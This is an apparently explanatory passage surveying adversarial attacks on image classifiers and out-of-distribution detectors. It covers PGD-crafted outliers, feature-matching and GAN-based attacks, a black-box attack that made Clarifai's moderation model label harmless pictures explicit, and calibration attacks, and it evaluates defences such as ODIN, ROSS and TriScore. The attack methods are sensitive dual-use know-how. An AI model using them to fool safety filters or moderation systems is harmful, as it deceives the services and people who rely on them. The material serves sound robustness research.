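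In one study, networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 0.53 on unaltered outliers, against 0.99 on familiar images. Earlier studies by Hein and colleagues and by Qadeer and colleagues measured 0.80 or more on house numbers, so the figure varies a good deal with the network and the outliers. But even 0.80 would fall below a threshold of 0.995.

To examine whether an attacker can choose the label, Sehwag and colleagues took 1,000 images from each of five outlier sources and averaged one network's confidence in each of the ten classes. With handwritten digits, the average was 0.62 for the class the network favoured most and 0.00 for the one it favoured least. With random noise, the averages were 0.97 and 0.00. An attacker who wanted noise labelled as the favoured class would hardly need to alter it, but would have to alter it to get any of the other nine labels. When the researchers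 altered images to target a particular class, the network's average confidence in that class was at least 0.99 for every class and every source.

They call the altered images OOD adversarial examples. Starting from an outlier x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that the classifier f returns the target class T:

f(x + δ) = T, with no value in δ larger than ε.

Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons to limit the change to x even though the classifier has no correct label for it. The attacker may need to preserve what the picture shows, so that a harmless photograph still looks harmless. A limit also lets researchers measure how close such examples lie to an arbitrary starting point. If x is noise, there is nothing to preserve, so a real attacker could ignore the limit and do better than the published figures.

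### How the attack finds the change

The attacker first needs a number that measures how far the network is from giving the desired answer. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p_T), where p_T is the network's confidence in the target class. In the invented beach ball example, the logits were 4 for stop, −3 for yield and −4 for speed limit. If the attacker wants "speed limit", p_T is 0.0003 and the loss is 8.0. At a confidence of 0.999, the loss would be 0.001.

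Projected gradient descent (PGD) lowers this loss in many small steps. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose. Each step moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

x_(n+1) = Π( x_n − α × sign(gradient of the loss at x_n) ).

The sign function keeps only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same amount, α. If a value has moved further than the budget allows, the projection Π returns it to the edge of the budget. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 8, α is 2, and the gradient for this value stays positive. The first four steps take the value to 118, 116, 114 and 112. The fifth would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back to 112.

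Such small changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values. Suppose that changing any value by 1 moves the gap between the target's logit and its rival's by 0.0004. Changing every value by 8, each in the direction that favours the target, moves the gap by 3,072 × 8 × 0.0004 = 9.8. With two classes, that raises the confidence in the target from 0.5 to 0.9999. In a real network, the effect of each pixel shifts as the image changes, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient at every step. Sehwag and colleagues ran between 100 and 1,000 steps and found that 100 were usually enough.

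They also used a second loss, which compares logits directly:

loss = max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ).

This loss stops falling once the target leads every other class by κ, so κ sets how confident the finished example will be. With three classes, a lead of 6 gives a confidence of at least 0.995, the threshold for acting in the earlier example.

### Why high confidence also defeats the detector

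An attacker who lowers −ln(p_T) raises the same confidence that a softmax-based detector checks. At a threshold of 0.995, an image passes once its loss falls below 0.005, so the attacker needs no separate plan for the detector. Sehwag and colleagues make this point about confidence-based detectors in general. *HALO* (2025) similarly describes attacks on these detectors as pushing the class probabilities away from equality to make an outlier look familiar, or towards equality to make a familiar input look like an outlier.

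ODIN, a leading detector at the time of the 2019 study, makes a tiny change to each image and then divides the logits by 1,000 before applying softmax. With ten classes, its scores are therefore all close to 0.1 and depend almost entirely on how far the largest logit is above the average. An attack that raises the target's logit and lowers the rest increases this score too.

Sehwag and colleagues attacked ODIN and a classifier trained to give all labels equal probability on synthetic outliers. Both detectors accepted 95% of familiar images. The table shows the share of attacked outliers each detector missed, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

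| Source of the outlier | ODIN, ε = 8/255 | Second detector, ε = 8/255 | ODIN, ε = 16/255 | Second detector, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 46.4% | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (photographs of everyday objects) | 74.4% | 47.1% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 42.5% | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 4.6% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 20.9% | 4.2% | 21.9% |

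ODIN had caught more than 78% of the same kinds of outliers before the attack. Its good result on noise did not hold on a different network, where it missed nearly all the attacked noise, so the 4.2% has more to do with the first network than with noise.

The second detector did better, and its miss rate stayed well below 100% even when the researchers removed the limit on how much the attack could change the image. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients carried too little useful information to guide PGD. If so, a different attack might succeed, though the detector may really be resistant. Later researchers have also attacked newer detectors, including some that do not rely on softmax.

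### Defences built around the training images

Besides the detectors, Sehwag and colleagues tested 11 networks in their 2019 study, each trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training set, they took outliers from five other sources. Some of the networks had defences against ordinary adversarial examples. The best known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack each training image with PGD and then adjust the network to give the right label anyway.

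The attack quickly reached a 100% success rate on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, from both familiar and unfamiliar images. The next table shows the results for an adversarially trained network at a budget of 8/255, the same budget as in training. All the attacks were targeted, and the researchers chose either a random target or the class the network had ranked last for the unaltered image.

| Starting image | Success, random target | Success, last-ranked target |
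|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.1% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Random noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |

Adversarial training makes the network's answers stable under small changes to each training image. It doesn't train for the same stability around unrelated images, such as a face, a vase or a patch of noise, so an attacker can start from one of those. The network's mean confidence was 0.86 on successful attacks that started from noise and 0.81 on those that started from familiar images.

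The results in the last column weaken the claim that an attacker can obtain any label. When the target was the class the network had ranked last, no source gave a success rate above 12.2%, and for noise the rate fell from 87.9% to 7.1%. An attacker with many starting images to choose from would presumably look for one where the network already ranks the target fairly high. Handwritten digits were also worse starting points than familiar images. Sehwag and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the digit images' unusual structure.

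The difference was larger for an adversarially trained network that recognised digits. With a much larger perturbation limit, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded 1.5% of the time when it started from a digit, 97.6% when it started from a CIFAR-10 image, and 100% when it started from noise.

One defence uses a mathematically proven upper limit on how much harm any change within the budget could do. Engineers compute this limit during training and adjust the network to lower it. For digits, the attack then succeeded only 0.6% of the time when it started from familiar images, but 72.1% of the time when it started from ImageNet pictures. On CIFAR-10, starting from noise instead of familiar images raised the success rate only from 15.1% to 29.1%, and the successful attacks had a mean confidence of 0.32, which almost any threshold would reject. However, the defence left the network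 with an accuracy of just 66% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

### Training on attacked outliers

If the problem is that training doesn't cover other starting points, engineers could try to cover them. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks*, had already suggested that adversarial examples exist partly because classifiers must label inputs from regions with no training data. They proposed an augmented network trained without any adversarial examples. It detected some black-box attacks and made white-box attacks harder, but these were single-step attacks, which are weaker than PGD.

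Sehwag and colleagues combined the two ideas. They gave the classifier an extra "background" class and attacked outliers during training, with "background" as the correct answer for every one of them. The training loss was a weighted sum,

α × (loss on attacked familiar images) + (1 − α) × (loss on attacked outliers).

They used either 5,000 outliers from one source or 5,000 from each of four sources, with a separate background class for each of the four. The table shows how often attacks with a random target then succeeded.

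| Outliers used in training | Attack from ImageNet, ε = 8/255 | Attack from ImageNet, ε = 16/255 | Attack from VOC12, ε = 8/255 | Attack from VOC12, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 84% | 55% | 91% |
| ImageNet | 7% | 39% | 36% | 85% |
| VOC12 | 16% | 55% | 32% | 81% |
| Four sources | 9% | 49% | 32% | 80% |

At 8/255 the repair helped a good deal, and it gave some protection against attacks from sources the network had not seen. Training on ImageNet outliers reduced the success rate of attacks that started from noise to zero, but training on handwritten digits gave almost no protection against attacks that started from photographs. The repair lowered accuracy on familiar images by at most 1 percentage point with one source of outliers and 3.1 points with four.

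Doubling the attack budget from 8/255 to 16/255 undid much of this protection. At 16/255, attacks that started from VOC12 images succeeded about 80% of the time even when the network had trained on VOC12. After the same training, attacks that started from noise succeeded 24% of the time at 8/255 and every time at 16/255. The networks had trained against changes of at most 8/255, but an attacker can make larger ones. Sehwag and colleagues call robustness against all outliers the main unsolved problem.

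### Copying the features of a familiar image

Pearce and colleagues found that some ordinary outliers overlap with familiar images in the network's final features. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, create this overlap on purpose. Their method also changes an image in small steps within a budget, but it lowers the squared distance between that image's final features and those of a chosen familiar image, instead of aiming for a target label. If the features match, the network gives the outlier the same label and confidence as the familiar image.

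Liang and colleagues started with a chest X-ray, a CT scan of lungs and random noise, and altered each to match, in turn, the features of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. On two networks, the average error in the features was mostly below 0.1% of the largest feature. Softmax confidence separated the ImageNet pictures from the altered noise with an AUROC of 50%, no better than guessing. For the altered X-ray and CT scan, the AUROC was between 63% and 65%.

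A counting argument shows why such matches must exist. One of the networks takes 150,528 numbers per image, each with 256 possible values, so there are 2^1,204,224 possible images. It compresses each image into 512 features of 32 bits, which allow at most 2^16,384 combinations. Enormous numbers of images must therefore share the same features, and hardly any of them are familiar. The argument does not prove that a match lies close to any particular X-ray, but the experiments repeatedly found one. Liang and colleagues use the same numbers to argue that nobody could collect enough outliers to fix the problem through training.

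*Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) describes similar matches in transformers that handle both pictures and text. Pictures of a vase, a train and a cake had nearly the same features and received the label "zebra". A little random noise can break these matches. In the same paper, pictures of parachutes altered to pass for other classes kept their false labels under noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, but at 0.03 most were labeled "parachute" again. An attacker who has to print the image and rely on someone else's camera would need a more robust match.

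A detector that also uses the image itself may still catch such a match. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If an X-ray has the compressed features of Santa Claus, the autoencoder rebuilds Santa Claus, and the difference from the X-ray reveals the attack. Liang and colleagues argue this but did not test it. Sehwag and colleagues had tested a similar defence, MagNet, which compares each image with its rebuilt version, using an attack that accounted for this comparison. Against a digit classifier, at most 1.2% of attacks from outliers succeeded, because the rebuilt images differed from the originals by about ten times the permitted amount. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, more than 92% succeeded from every outlier source except handwritten digits.

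### Searching the outputs of an image generator

Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, do not alter pixels at all. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. If G is the generator, z the list of numbers and F the classifier under attack, they look for the z that minimises

loss(F(G(z)), T).

With white-box access, the attacker follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the list of numbers. With black-box access, the attacker varies the numbers along a set of directions and keeps the changes that lower the loss, using up to 25,000 queries.

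Hu and Pang used a generator of human faces and one of cartoon faces to attack classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on 43 classes of German traffic signs. White-box attacks produced the target label in 97% to 100% of attempts. Black-box attacks succeeded in 83% to 97% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 62% to 92% on traffic signs.

With white-box access, PGD did almost as well, succeeding at least 95% of the time from the same kinds of faces. With black-box access to one of the traffic sign classifiers, the generator attack succeeded about 90% of the time, while the best of four existing methods reached 27%. This comparison favours the generator because the existing methods could change each pixel by at most 8/255, while a search through a generator can move from one face to a completely different one. The attack on undefended classifiers stops as soon as the target label ranks first, so we cannot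 tell from these success rates whether the confidence would pass a high threshold.

Hu and Pang's tests against detectors address that question more directly, because an attack succeeded only if the image got past the detector and received the target label. Against ODIN, the white-box attack succeeded in 69% to 96% of attempts. Hu and Pang also tested two defences that train on ImageNet pictures as outliers. Outlier exposure uses the pictures as they are, while ATOM also attacks them during training, much as Sehwag and colleagues did. Both defences accepted fewer than 0.3% of ordinary outliers. Under the white-box attack, outlier exposure let through 13% to 73% of images and ATOM 55% to 86%. The black-box attack succeeded much less often against ATOM, in 11% to 34% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 3% on traffic signs.

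The lower white-box figures probably understate the risk. Against outlier exposure on one CIFAR-10 network, attacks starting from cartoon faces succeeded 13% of the time with white-box access and 63% with black-box access. An attacker with white-box access can also run the black-box attack, so the 13% reflects a poor search. Switching to another standard optimisation method raised the success rate against ATOM from 86% to 99% in one test. All these percentages are rough because Hu and Pang made only ten attempts per class, or 100 for each CIFAR-10 classifier.

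### An attack on a commercial service

In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues warned that fooling images might one day deceive security cameras, search engines and driverless cars. Most experiments since then have used networks that the researchers ran themselves, including the traffic sign classifier that Sehwag and colleagues fooled with printed logos and custom signs. Sehwag and colleagues also attacked one commercial system, Clarifai's content-moderation model, which gives a picture a confidence for each of five classes: safe, suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs.

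The attackers had no access to the model's internals and could only send it pictures and read its confidence in each of five classes. To estimate the gradient, they changed a group of pixels slightly, sent the picture again, and divided the change in confidence by the change in the pixels. They began with 30 harmless pictures, ten each of handwritten digits, clothing and noise, all of which the model labelled as safe. They moved every picture into each of the other four classes, with an average of 3,000 queries. One picture went from "safe" with a confidence of 0.96 to "explicit" with a confidence of 0.9, after pixel changes of at most 16/255.

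The attacker's aim here would be to waste people's time. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that someone could upload so many of these pictures from fake accounts that human moderators would spend their days reviewing harmless material. Similar mistakes can happen by accident, as when the London Metropolitan Police's software for detecting nudity reportedly flagged pictures of deserts. Sehwag and colleagues did not try to flood a real moderation team. The mean confidence of their attacks was 0.7, so a service that sent only near-certain cases to its moderators would have ignored many of them.

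## Attacks on the detectors that screen out unfamiliar inputs

Engineers attach a post-hoc detector to a classifier they have already trained, and the detector computes a familiarity score from the classifier's outputs or internal values. ODIN, one such detector, missed at least 97% of attacked photographs in 2019 at a budget of 16/255. Newer post-hoc detectors use other scores, but an attacker can target those too.

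### Three ways to score familiarity

The oldest score is the softmax confidence itself, also known as the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = the largest p_k.

In the invented example, this was 0.980 for the stop sign and 0.999 for the beach ball, so the ball ranked as more familiar.

A second score, the energy, uses the logits before softmax discards their overall size. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, give the standard formula as

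E(x) = −T × ln(exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)),

where z_k is the logit of class k and T is a temperature. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so a detector can use −E as its familiarity score. With T = 1, the sign's logits of 6, 2 and 0 give a score of 6.02, and the ball's logits of 4, −3 and −4 give 4.00. The energy score therefore ranks the two correctly. Subtracting 100 from every logit would lower it by 100, whereas softmax confidence would not change.

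A third kind of score measures distance in feature space. The k-nearest-neighbour detector uses

S(x) = −‖h(x) − h_k‖,

where h(x) is the list of the input's final features and h_k is the list for the k-th closest training image. If the two lists were (5, 1) and (2, 5), the distance would be 5 and the score −5. On ImageNet, this detector has to store and search 1.28 million lists.

Gursoy and Mansard compared these scores on four ImageNet networks, two convolutional (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers. The table gives the AUROC on ordinary outliers, averaged over near and far ones.

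| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.6% | 87.1% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| Energy | 82.7% | 92.1% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.6% | 90.3% | 82.5% | 80.5% |

The energy score did best of the three on the convolutional networks and worst on the transformers, so an engineer needs to test the scores on a given network before choosing one.

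### Raising and lowering the score

A detector accepts an input when its score S(x) is at least some threshold τ. In an acceptance attack, the attacker starts from an outlier and looks for a small change δ that maximizes S(x + δ), so that the detector accepts the changed input. A refusal attack starts from a familiar input and minimizes S(x + δ) instead, so that the detector rejects it.

An attacker can easily raise the energy score. Its slope with respect to the logit of class k equals p_k, the softmax probability of that class. For the ball, the probability of "stop" is 0.9988, so the score rises almost one for one with the "stop" logit. Raising that logit from 4 to about 6 gives the ball the same score as the sign. If each pixel value has the same small effect as in the earlier PGD example, changing all 3,072 values of a small image by 2 would raise the logit by about 2.5, more than the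 increase of about 2 that the attacker needs.

Distance scores are vulnerable to feature matching. The attack that Liang and colleagues ran on X-rays and noise makes an image's features almost identical to those of a chosen picture. If that picture comes from the training set, the distance between the two falls almost to zero.

In a system with a reject option, an acceptance attack prevents a handover when the system most needs one, while a refusal attack causes unnecessary handovers. In the earlier cost example, acting on the beach ball costs 1,000 units and each unnecessary handover costs 5, so an attacker would have to make the system refuse 200 genuine signs to do as much damage as one beach ball. But the figure of 5 applies only when somebody is free to take over. A car with no attentive driver may have to stop in traffic, and a clinic may have too few doctors to read every scan that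 the system refuses.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues draw the same distinction in computer-security terms in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. Making a system overconfident violates its integrity, while making it underconfident violates its availability, because people start to disregard its outputs. In their medical example, an attacker raises the uncertainty reported for tumour outlines, which burdens a doctor with unnecessary checks. In their example of the opposite attack, which lowers the reported uncertainty, police using a crowd-counting system might trust a count that bad lighting had made too low.

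### How the scores hold up

In May 2026, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio tested both attacks on a range of post-hoc detectors in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. They used 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over three training runs. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. The attacker had white-box access and ran 40 steps of PGD, following the gradient of the detector's score.

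The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for three detectors. The third, fDBD, estimates how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes, since outliers tend to lie closer to those boundaries.

| Score | Acceptance, 2/255 | Acceptance, 4/255 | Acceptance, 8/255 | Refusal, 2/255 | Refusal, 4/255 | Refusal, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% | 68.4% | 48.7% | 27.9% |
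| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% | 72.3% | 51.2% | 20.8% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% | 76.2% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

At 8/255, the acceptance attack cut the AUROC of softmax confidence to 3.76%, compared with 50% for guessing. A random CIFAR-10 picture therefore scored higher than a random attacked outlier in only about 1 of 27 pairs. The FPR95 was 99.99%. The energy score beat softmax confidence on ordinary outliers for some networks, but it did no better against this attack.

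The refusal attack did less damage than the acceptance attack on CIFAR-10, though with perturbations of 8/255 it also left all three detectors worse than guessing. On CIFAR-100, it hurt the energy detector more, leaving it with an AUROC of 2.1%, compared with 5.2% under the acceptance attack.

### Scoring noisy copies

Stoica and colleagues propose a defence called ROSS, which can use any of these scores as its base. It makes 25 copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and computes each copy's base score. It then takes the median of the 25 scores and their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. A single extreme score changes neither much. For example, the five scores 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95 have a median of 0.90. Their distances from it are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.05, so the median absolute deviation is 0.01.

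The idea is that a classifier behaves smoothly around familiar images and erratically around outliers, so the scores of an outlier's copies should vary more. ROSS therefore adds a bonus for stability. If m is the median, s the spread and t a threshold that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed, the final score is

min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) × (1 + λ/s),

where λ sets the size of the bonus and is usually 0.05. Take t = 0.70 and two images with a median of 0.90. A spread of 0.01 gives 0.70 + 0.20 × 6 = 1.90, and a spread of 0.10 gives 0.70 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 1.00. An image with a median of 0.60 scores 0.60 whatever its spread. Without this restriction, ROSS would reward far outliers whose scores are low but steady.

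Stoica and colleagues compare ROSS with PRO and ODIN, two detectors that also perturb each input before scoring it. PRO perturbs the input to lower its score, because outliers' scores tend to drop further, while ODIN perturbs it to raise the classifier's confidence. The next table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 under the same attacks.

| Detector | Acceptance, 2/255 | Acceptance, 4/255 | Acceptance, 8/255 | Refusal, 2/255 | Refusal, 4/255 | Refusal, 8/255 |
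|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% | 69.1% | 50.4% | 24.8% |
| PRO on fDBD | 74.9% | 47.6% | 19.6% | 82.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| ROSS on softmax confidence | 77.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% | 77.7% | 69.7% | 52.3% |
| ROSS on fDBD | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 74.3% | 59.1% |

At 8/255, ROSS raised the AUROC of softmax confidence under the acceptance attack from 3.76% to 52.65%. Its best result was 58.81%, with fDBD as the base score and an FPR95 of 82%. That is much higher than the undefended scores but still close to the 50% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, the best result was 44.7%, which is worse than guessing. ROSS is more useful against smaller changes. At 2/255, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 81% in both directions.

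Stoica and colleagues argue that PRO and ODIN each protect against one attack and expose the system to the other, because each moves the input in a fixed direction. Some of the CIFAR-100 results at 4/255 fit this explanation. ODIN's AUROC was 31.4% under the acceptance attack and 27.8% under the refusal attack (the paper's discussion swaps these two figures), and adding PRO to fDBD lowered its AUROC under the acceptance attack from 30.4% to 28.4%. But on CIFAR-10, PRO improved fDBD under both attacks, and ODIN did far worse under the acceptance attack, even though its upward push should help against that attack. Plain softmax confidence, which doesn't perturb the input, had just as large a gap between the two attacks, so the direction of the push can explain only part of the difference.

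The evidence for the stability bonus is also mixed. Stoica and colleagues tested the spread alone as a detector, using a base score called GEN that measures how evenly the classifier divides its probability among the classes. The AUROC was 70% on CIFAR-10 but 34% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. On the latter two, the scores of familiar images varied more than those of outliers, the reverse of what the theory predicts. On ImageNet without an attack, ROSS reached 84.21% and the median alone reached 84.18%, so nearly all of ROSS's performance there came from taking a median over noisy copies.

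A drawback of the noise is that it blurs the differences between familiar and unfamiliar images. The table shows results for ROSS on CIFAR-10 with GEN as the base score.

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, no attack | FPR95, no attack | AUROC, acceptance at 4/255 | AUROC, acceptance at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 32% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 36% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
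| 0.1 | 84.7% | 46% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 82% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

At the noise level Stoica and colleagues chose, 0.1, the FPR95 on clean images is 46%, up from 32% at the lowest noise level, though they call the loss minimal. A system that rarely meets an attacker would still have the higher error rate on ordinary outliers. The method takes only slightly longer than softmax confidence, 11.4 milliseconds per image against 9.6, because a graphics processor can score the 25 copies together.

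### Was the attack strong enough?

In all these comparisons, the attacker followed the gradient of the base score on the image itself and ignored the noise, the median and the spread. A defence can look strong just because the attack was not designed to defeat it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. The usual way to attack a defence that uses random noise is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image so that each step works for most of them.

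In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues report such an attack on ROSS itself, using CIFAR-10, five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. It did worse than the ordinary attack, leaving ROSS's AUROC about 3 points higher and its FPR95 about 7 points lower. They explain that averaging over noisy copies gives a rougher gradient, and cite earlier work in which the method helped only when the noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.5. The black-box attacks they tried did not reliably lower ROSS's performance within a budget of 8/255.

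This is reassuring but limited. Using five copies probably matters little, because ROSS performs about as well with five as with 25. The more serious problem is that an attacker who knows the whole defence can always use the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse than the ordinary one shows a poor search rather than a strong defence. Hu and Pang's white-box attack on outlier exposure has the same problem. A better search might lower ROSS's figures at 2/255 and 4/255, where it looks useful. At 8/255 a better search would hardly matter, since the ordinary attack already brings ROSS close to guessing.

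In October 2026, Gursoy and Mansard tried a different remedy. Their detector, TriScore, combines three signals, on the theory that an attack is unlikely to leave all three looking normal:

- the energy, after subtracting each class's average logit on familiar images
- how small a change in the late features would bring the leading class level with its rivals
- how much the class probabilities change when the detector flips the image or crops its edges

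The detector TriScore gives the most weight to the signal furthest outside its usual range. To test it, Gursoy and Mansard altered ImageNet photographs with ten standard attacks on the classifier, most limited to changes of 4/255, and measured how well each detector distinguished the altered photographs from clean ones. None of the attacks were designed with a detector in mind. Even so, the average AUROC was only 58% to 61% for softmax confidence, 55% to 70% for energy and 55% to 59% for nearest neighbours, depending on the network. TriScore had the highest average on all four networks, at 62% to 72%, but led the next best detector by at most 2 points. On ordinary outliers, seven of the 15 other detectors outperformed TriScore.

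Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that TriScore is not robust against an attacker who knows how it works. The examples that defeated it often also got past energy, softmax confidence and several other scores, which the attack had not targeted. Gursoy and Mansard suggest adding randomness or steps that have no gradient. That would obstruct a gradient-based attack, but an attacker could still search for such examples by querying the system.

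Post-hoc detectors have a practical advantage because they don't change the classifier. Other defences, such as ATOM and *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), retrain it on attacked images.

### Attacks on uncertainty estimates

Some systems estimate uncertainty with more than a single softmax confidence. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their answers. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off a random part of it each time. In both methods, disagreement between the answers indicates uncertainty. Both approximate Bayesian inference, which would average over all the networks that fit the training data. DUQ, DUE and SNGP need only one run. DUQ measures how close an input's features are to the centre of each class, while DUE and SNGP add a Gaussian process, a statistical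 model that becomes less certain away from its training examples.

*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an attacker could make these methods confident about outliers. The white-box attack uses PGD to raise the model's confidence in the label it already ranks first. Models rejected any input on which their confidence was below 0.9. The table shows the share of images of house numbers that models trained on CIFAR-10 rejected.

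| Method | Unaltered | ε ≈ 4/255 | ε ≈ 8/255 | ε ≈ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 53% | about 40% | 59% | 76% |
| Ensemble, adversarially trained at 4/255 | 93% | 65% | 48% | 42% |
| Ensemble, adversarially trained at 8/255 | 98% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

SNGP went from rejecting 90% of the house numbers to accepting nearly all of them. DUE held up well here, but its rejection rate fell from 69% to 1% when Zeng and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, using a larger budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do on another. The table also covers only outliers. A model that rejected everything would score 100%, so DUQ's perfect result on unaltered images doesn't prove it useful.

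The plain ensemble seems to recover as the attack gets stronger, probably because Zeng and colleagues attacked ensembles with a single step, which can overshoot when it is large. They used ten steps against the other methods.

Ledda and colleagues used 150-step attacks on ensembles and got a very different result. They compared an ensemble of five networks with Monte Carlo dropout and DUQ. One of their attacks directly reduces the disagreement between predictions. Another, the stabilizing attack, pushes all the predictions towards the class that is already most likely. On familiar images at 8/255, the attacks cut the variance of the ensemble's predictions to around 0.000001, compared with around 0.0001 for a network trained with dropout. They conclude that the ensemble was the least robust method, though they suggest a larger one might do better.

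They then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 outliers from CIFAR-100 and had each model first reject the images it was most uncertain about. Without an attack, the models mostly rejected outliers. Under stronger attacks on the outliers, the models began to reject the CIFAR-10 images first.

Ledda and colleagues also show why uncertainty can seem to be a good defence against ordinary adversarial examples. As an attack pushes an image from one class towards another, uncertainty rises near the boundary between them and falls on the far side. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image where uncertainty is high. In an early test on CIFAR-10, a dropout-based detector caught 96% of adversarial examples with a false alarm rate of 1%. A later attack that also reduced the uncertainty got past it 98% of the time, although it needed unusually large changes to the images. An attack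 on an outlier can avoid this boundary by pushing the image towards the nearest class.

### Changing the confidence but not the label

Ledda and colleagues left refusal attacks to future work. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested attacks that raise or lower a model's confidence on familiar images without changing the predicted label. These attacks don't affect accuracy, so an engineer who monitors only accuracy would miss them.

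They describe four attacks. The first lowers the confidence of every prediction, and the second raises it. The third raises confidence when the predicted label is wrong and lowers it when the label is right, and the fourth moves it to a random value. The black-box version tries random changes to the input and keeps those that bring the confidence closer to the goal without changing the predicted label. The table gives this version's results for a transformer that recognised German traffic signs with 94.7% accuracy.

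| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.040 | – |
| Lower the confidence | 49.8% | 0.459 | 170 |
| Raise the confidence | 97.6% | 0.029 | 95 |
| Raise it when wrong, lower it when right | 50.9% | 0.519 | 137 |
| Random | 53.8% | 0.454 | 130 |

The first attack stops near 50% because it minimises the gap between the leading class and the runner-up. Once those two are level and share nearly all the probability, the leading class can't fall further without losing its place. At that level, a system with any cautious threshold would already hand over most of the signs, even though the labels are still right.

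Raising the confidence reduced the calibration error. The network was right 94.7% of the time, so an average confidence of 97.6% is only about 3 points too high. But the attack also raises the confidence of wrong predictions, which are the most important ones for a reject option to catch. The calibration error doesn't show this damage because it is an average.

The third attack is the worst case in theory. If a share q of the labels is right, the right predictions contribute q × (1 − 1/K) to the error, because the lowest possible confidence with K classes is 1/K. The wrong predictions, at a confidence of 1, contribute 1 − q. The total is 1 − q/K, or 0.978 for the 43 classes of traffic signs. The measured error of 0.519 is far below this limit.

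Lowering a confidence took fewer queries than raising it by the same amount. For traffic signs that a 50-layer network classified with about 90% confidence, lowering it by 10 points took 12 queries on average, while raising it by about as much took 98. Softmax explains part of the difference. A confidence of p requires the leading logit to be ln(p/(1 − p)) ahead of the other classes combined. Moving from 0.90 to 0.80 changes this lead by only 0.8, while moving from 0.90 to 0.99 changes it by 2.4.

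These attacks can also be hard to detect. SpectralDefense, a program that looks for adversarial examples, detected the ordinary black-box attack on the 50-layer traffic sign network with an AUROC of 99%. The AUROC was 83% for the version that lowers confidence and 50%, no better than chance, for the version that raises it. White-box attacks were easier to detect, with an AUROC of at least 94% whether they lowered or raised confidence.

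Obadinma and colleagues tested several defences, including their own, compression scaling. They assumed that an accurate classifier should seldom produce low confidence values, so their method maps low values into a higher and narrower range. On the 50-layer network, the calibration error under attack was 0.097 with compression scaling and 0.396 with temperature scaling. But compression scaling raises every low confidence, whether the cause is an attack, a half-hidden sign or an unfamiliar object. If the threshold stayed the same, the system would act on more inputs that it should hand over. Raising the threshold to compensate would bring back the needless refusals, because the rescaling does not change the order of the confidences.

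## Training networks to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs

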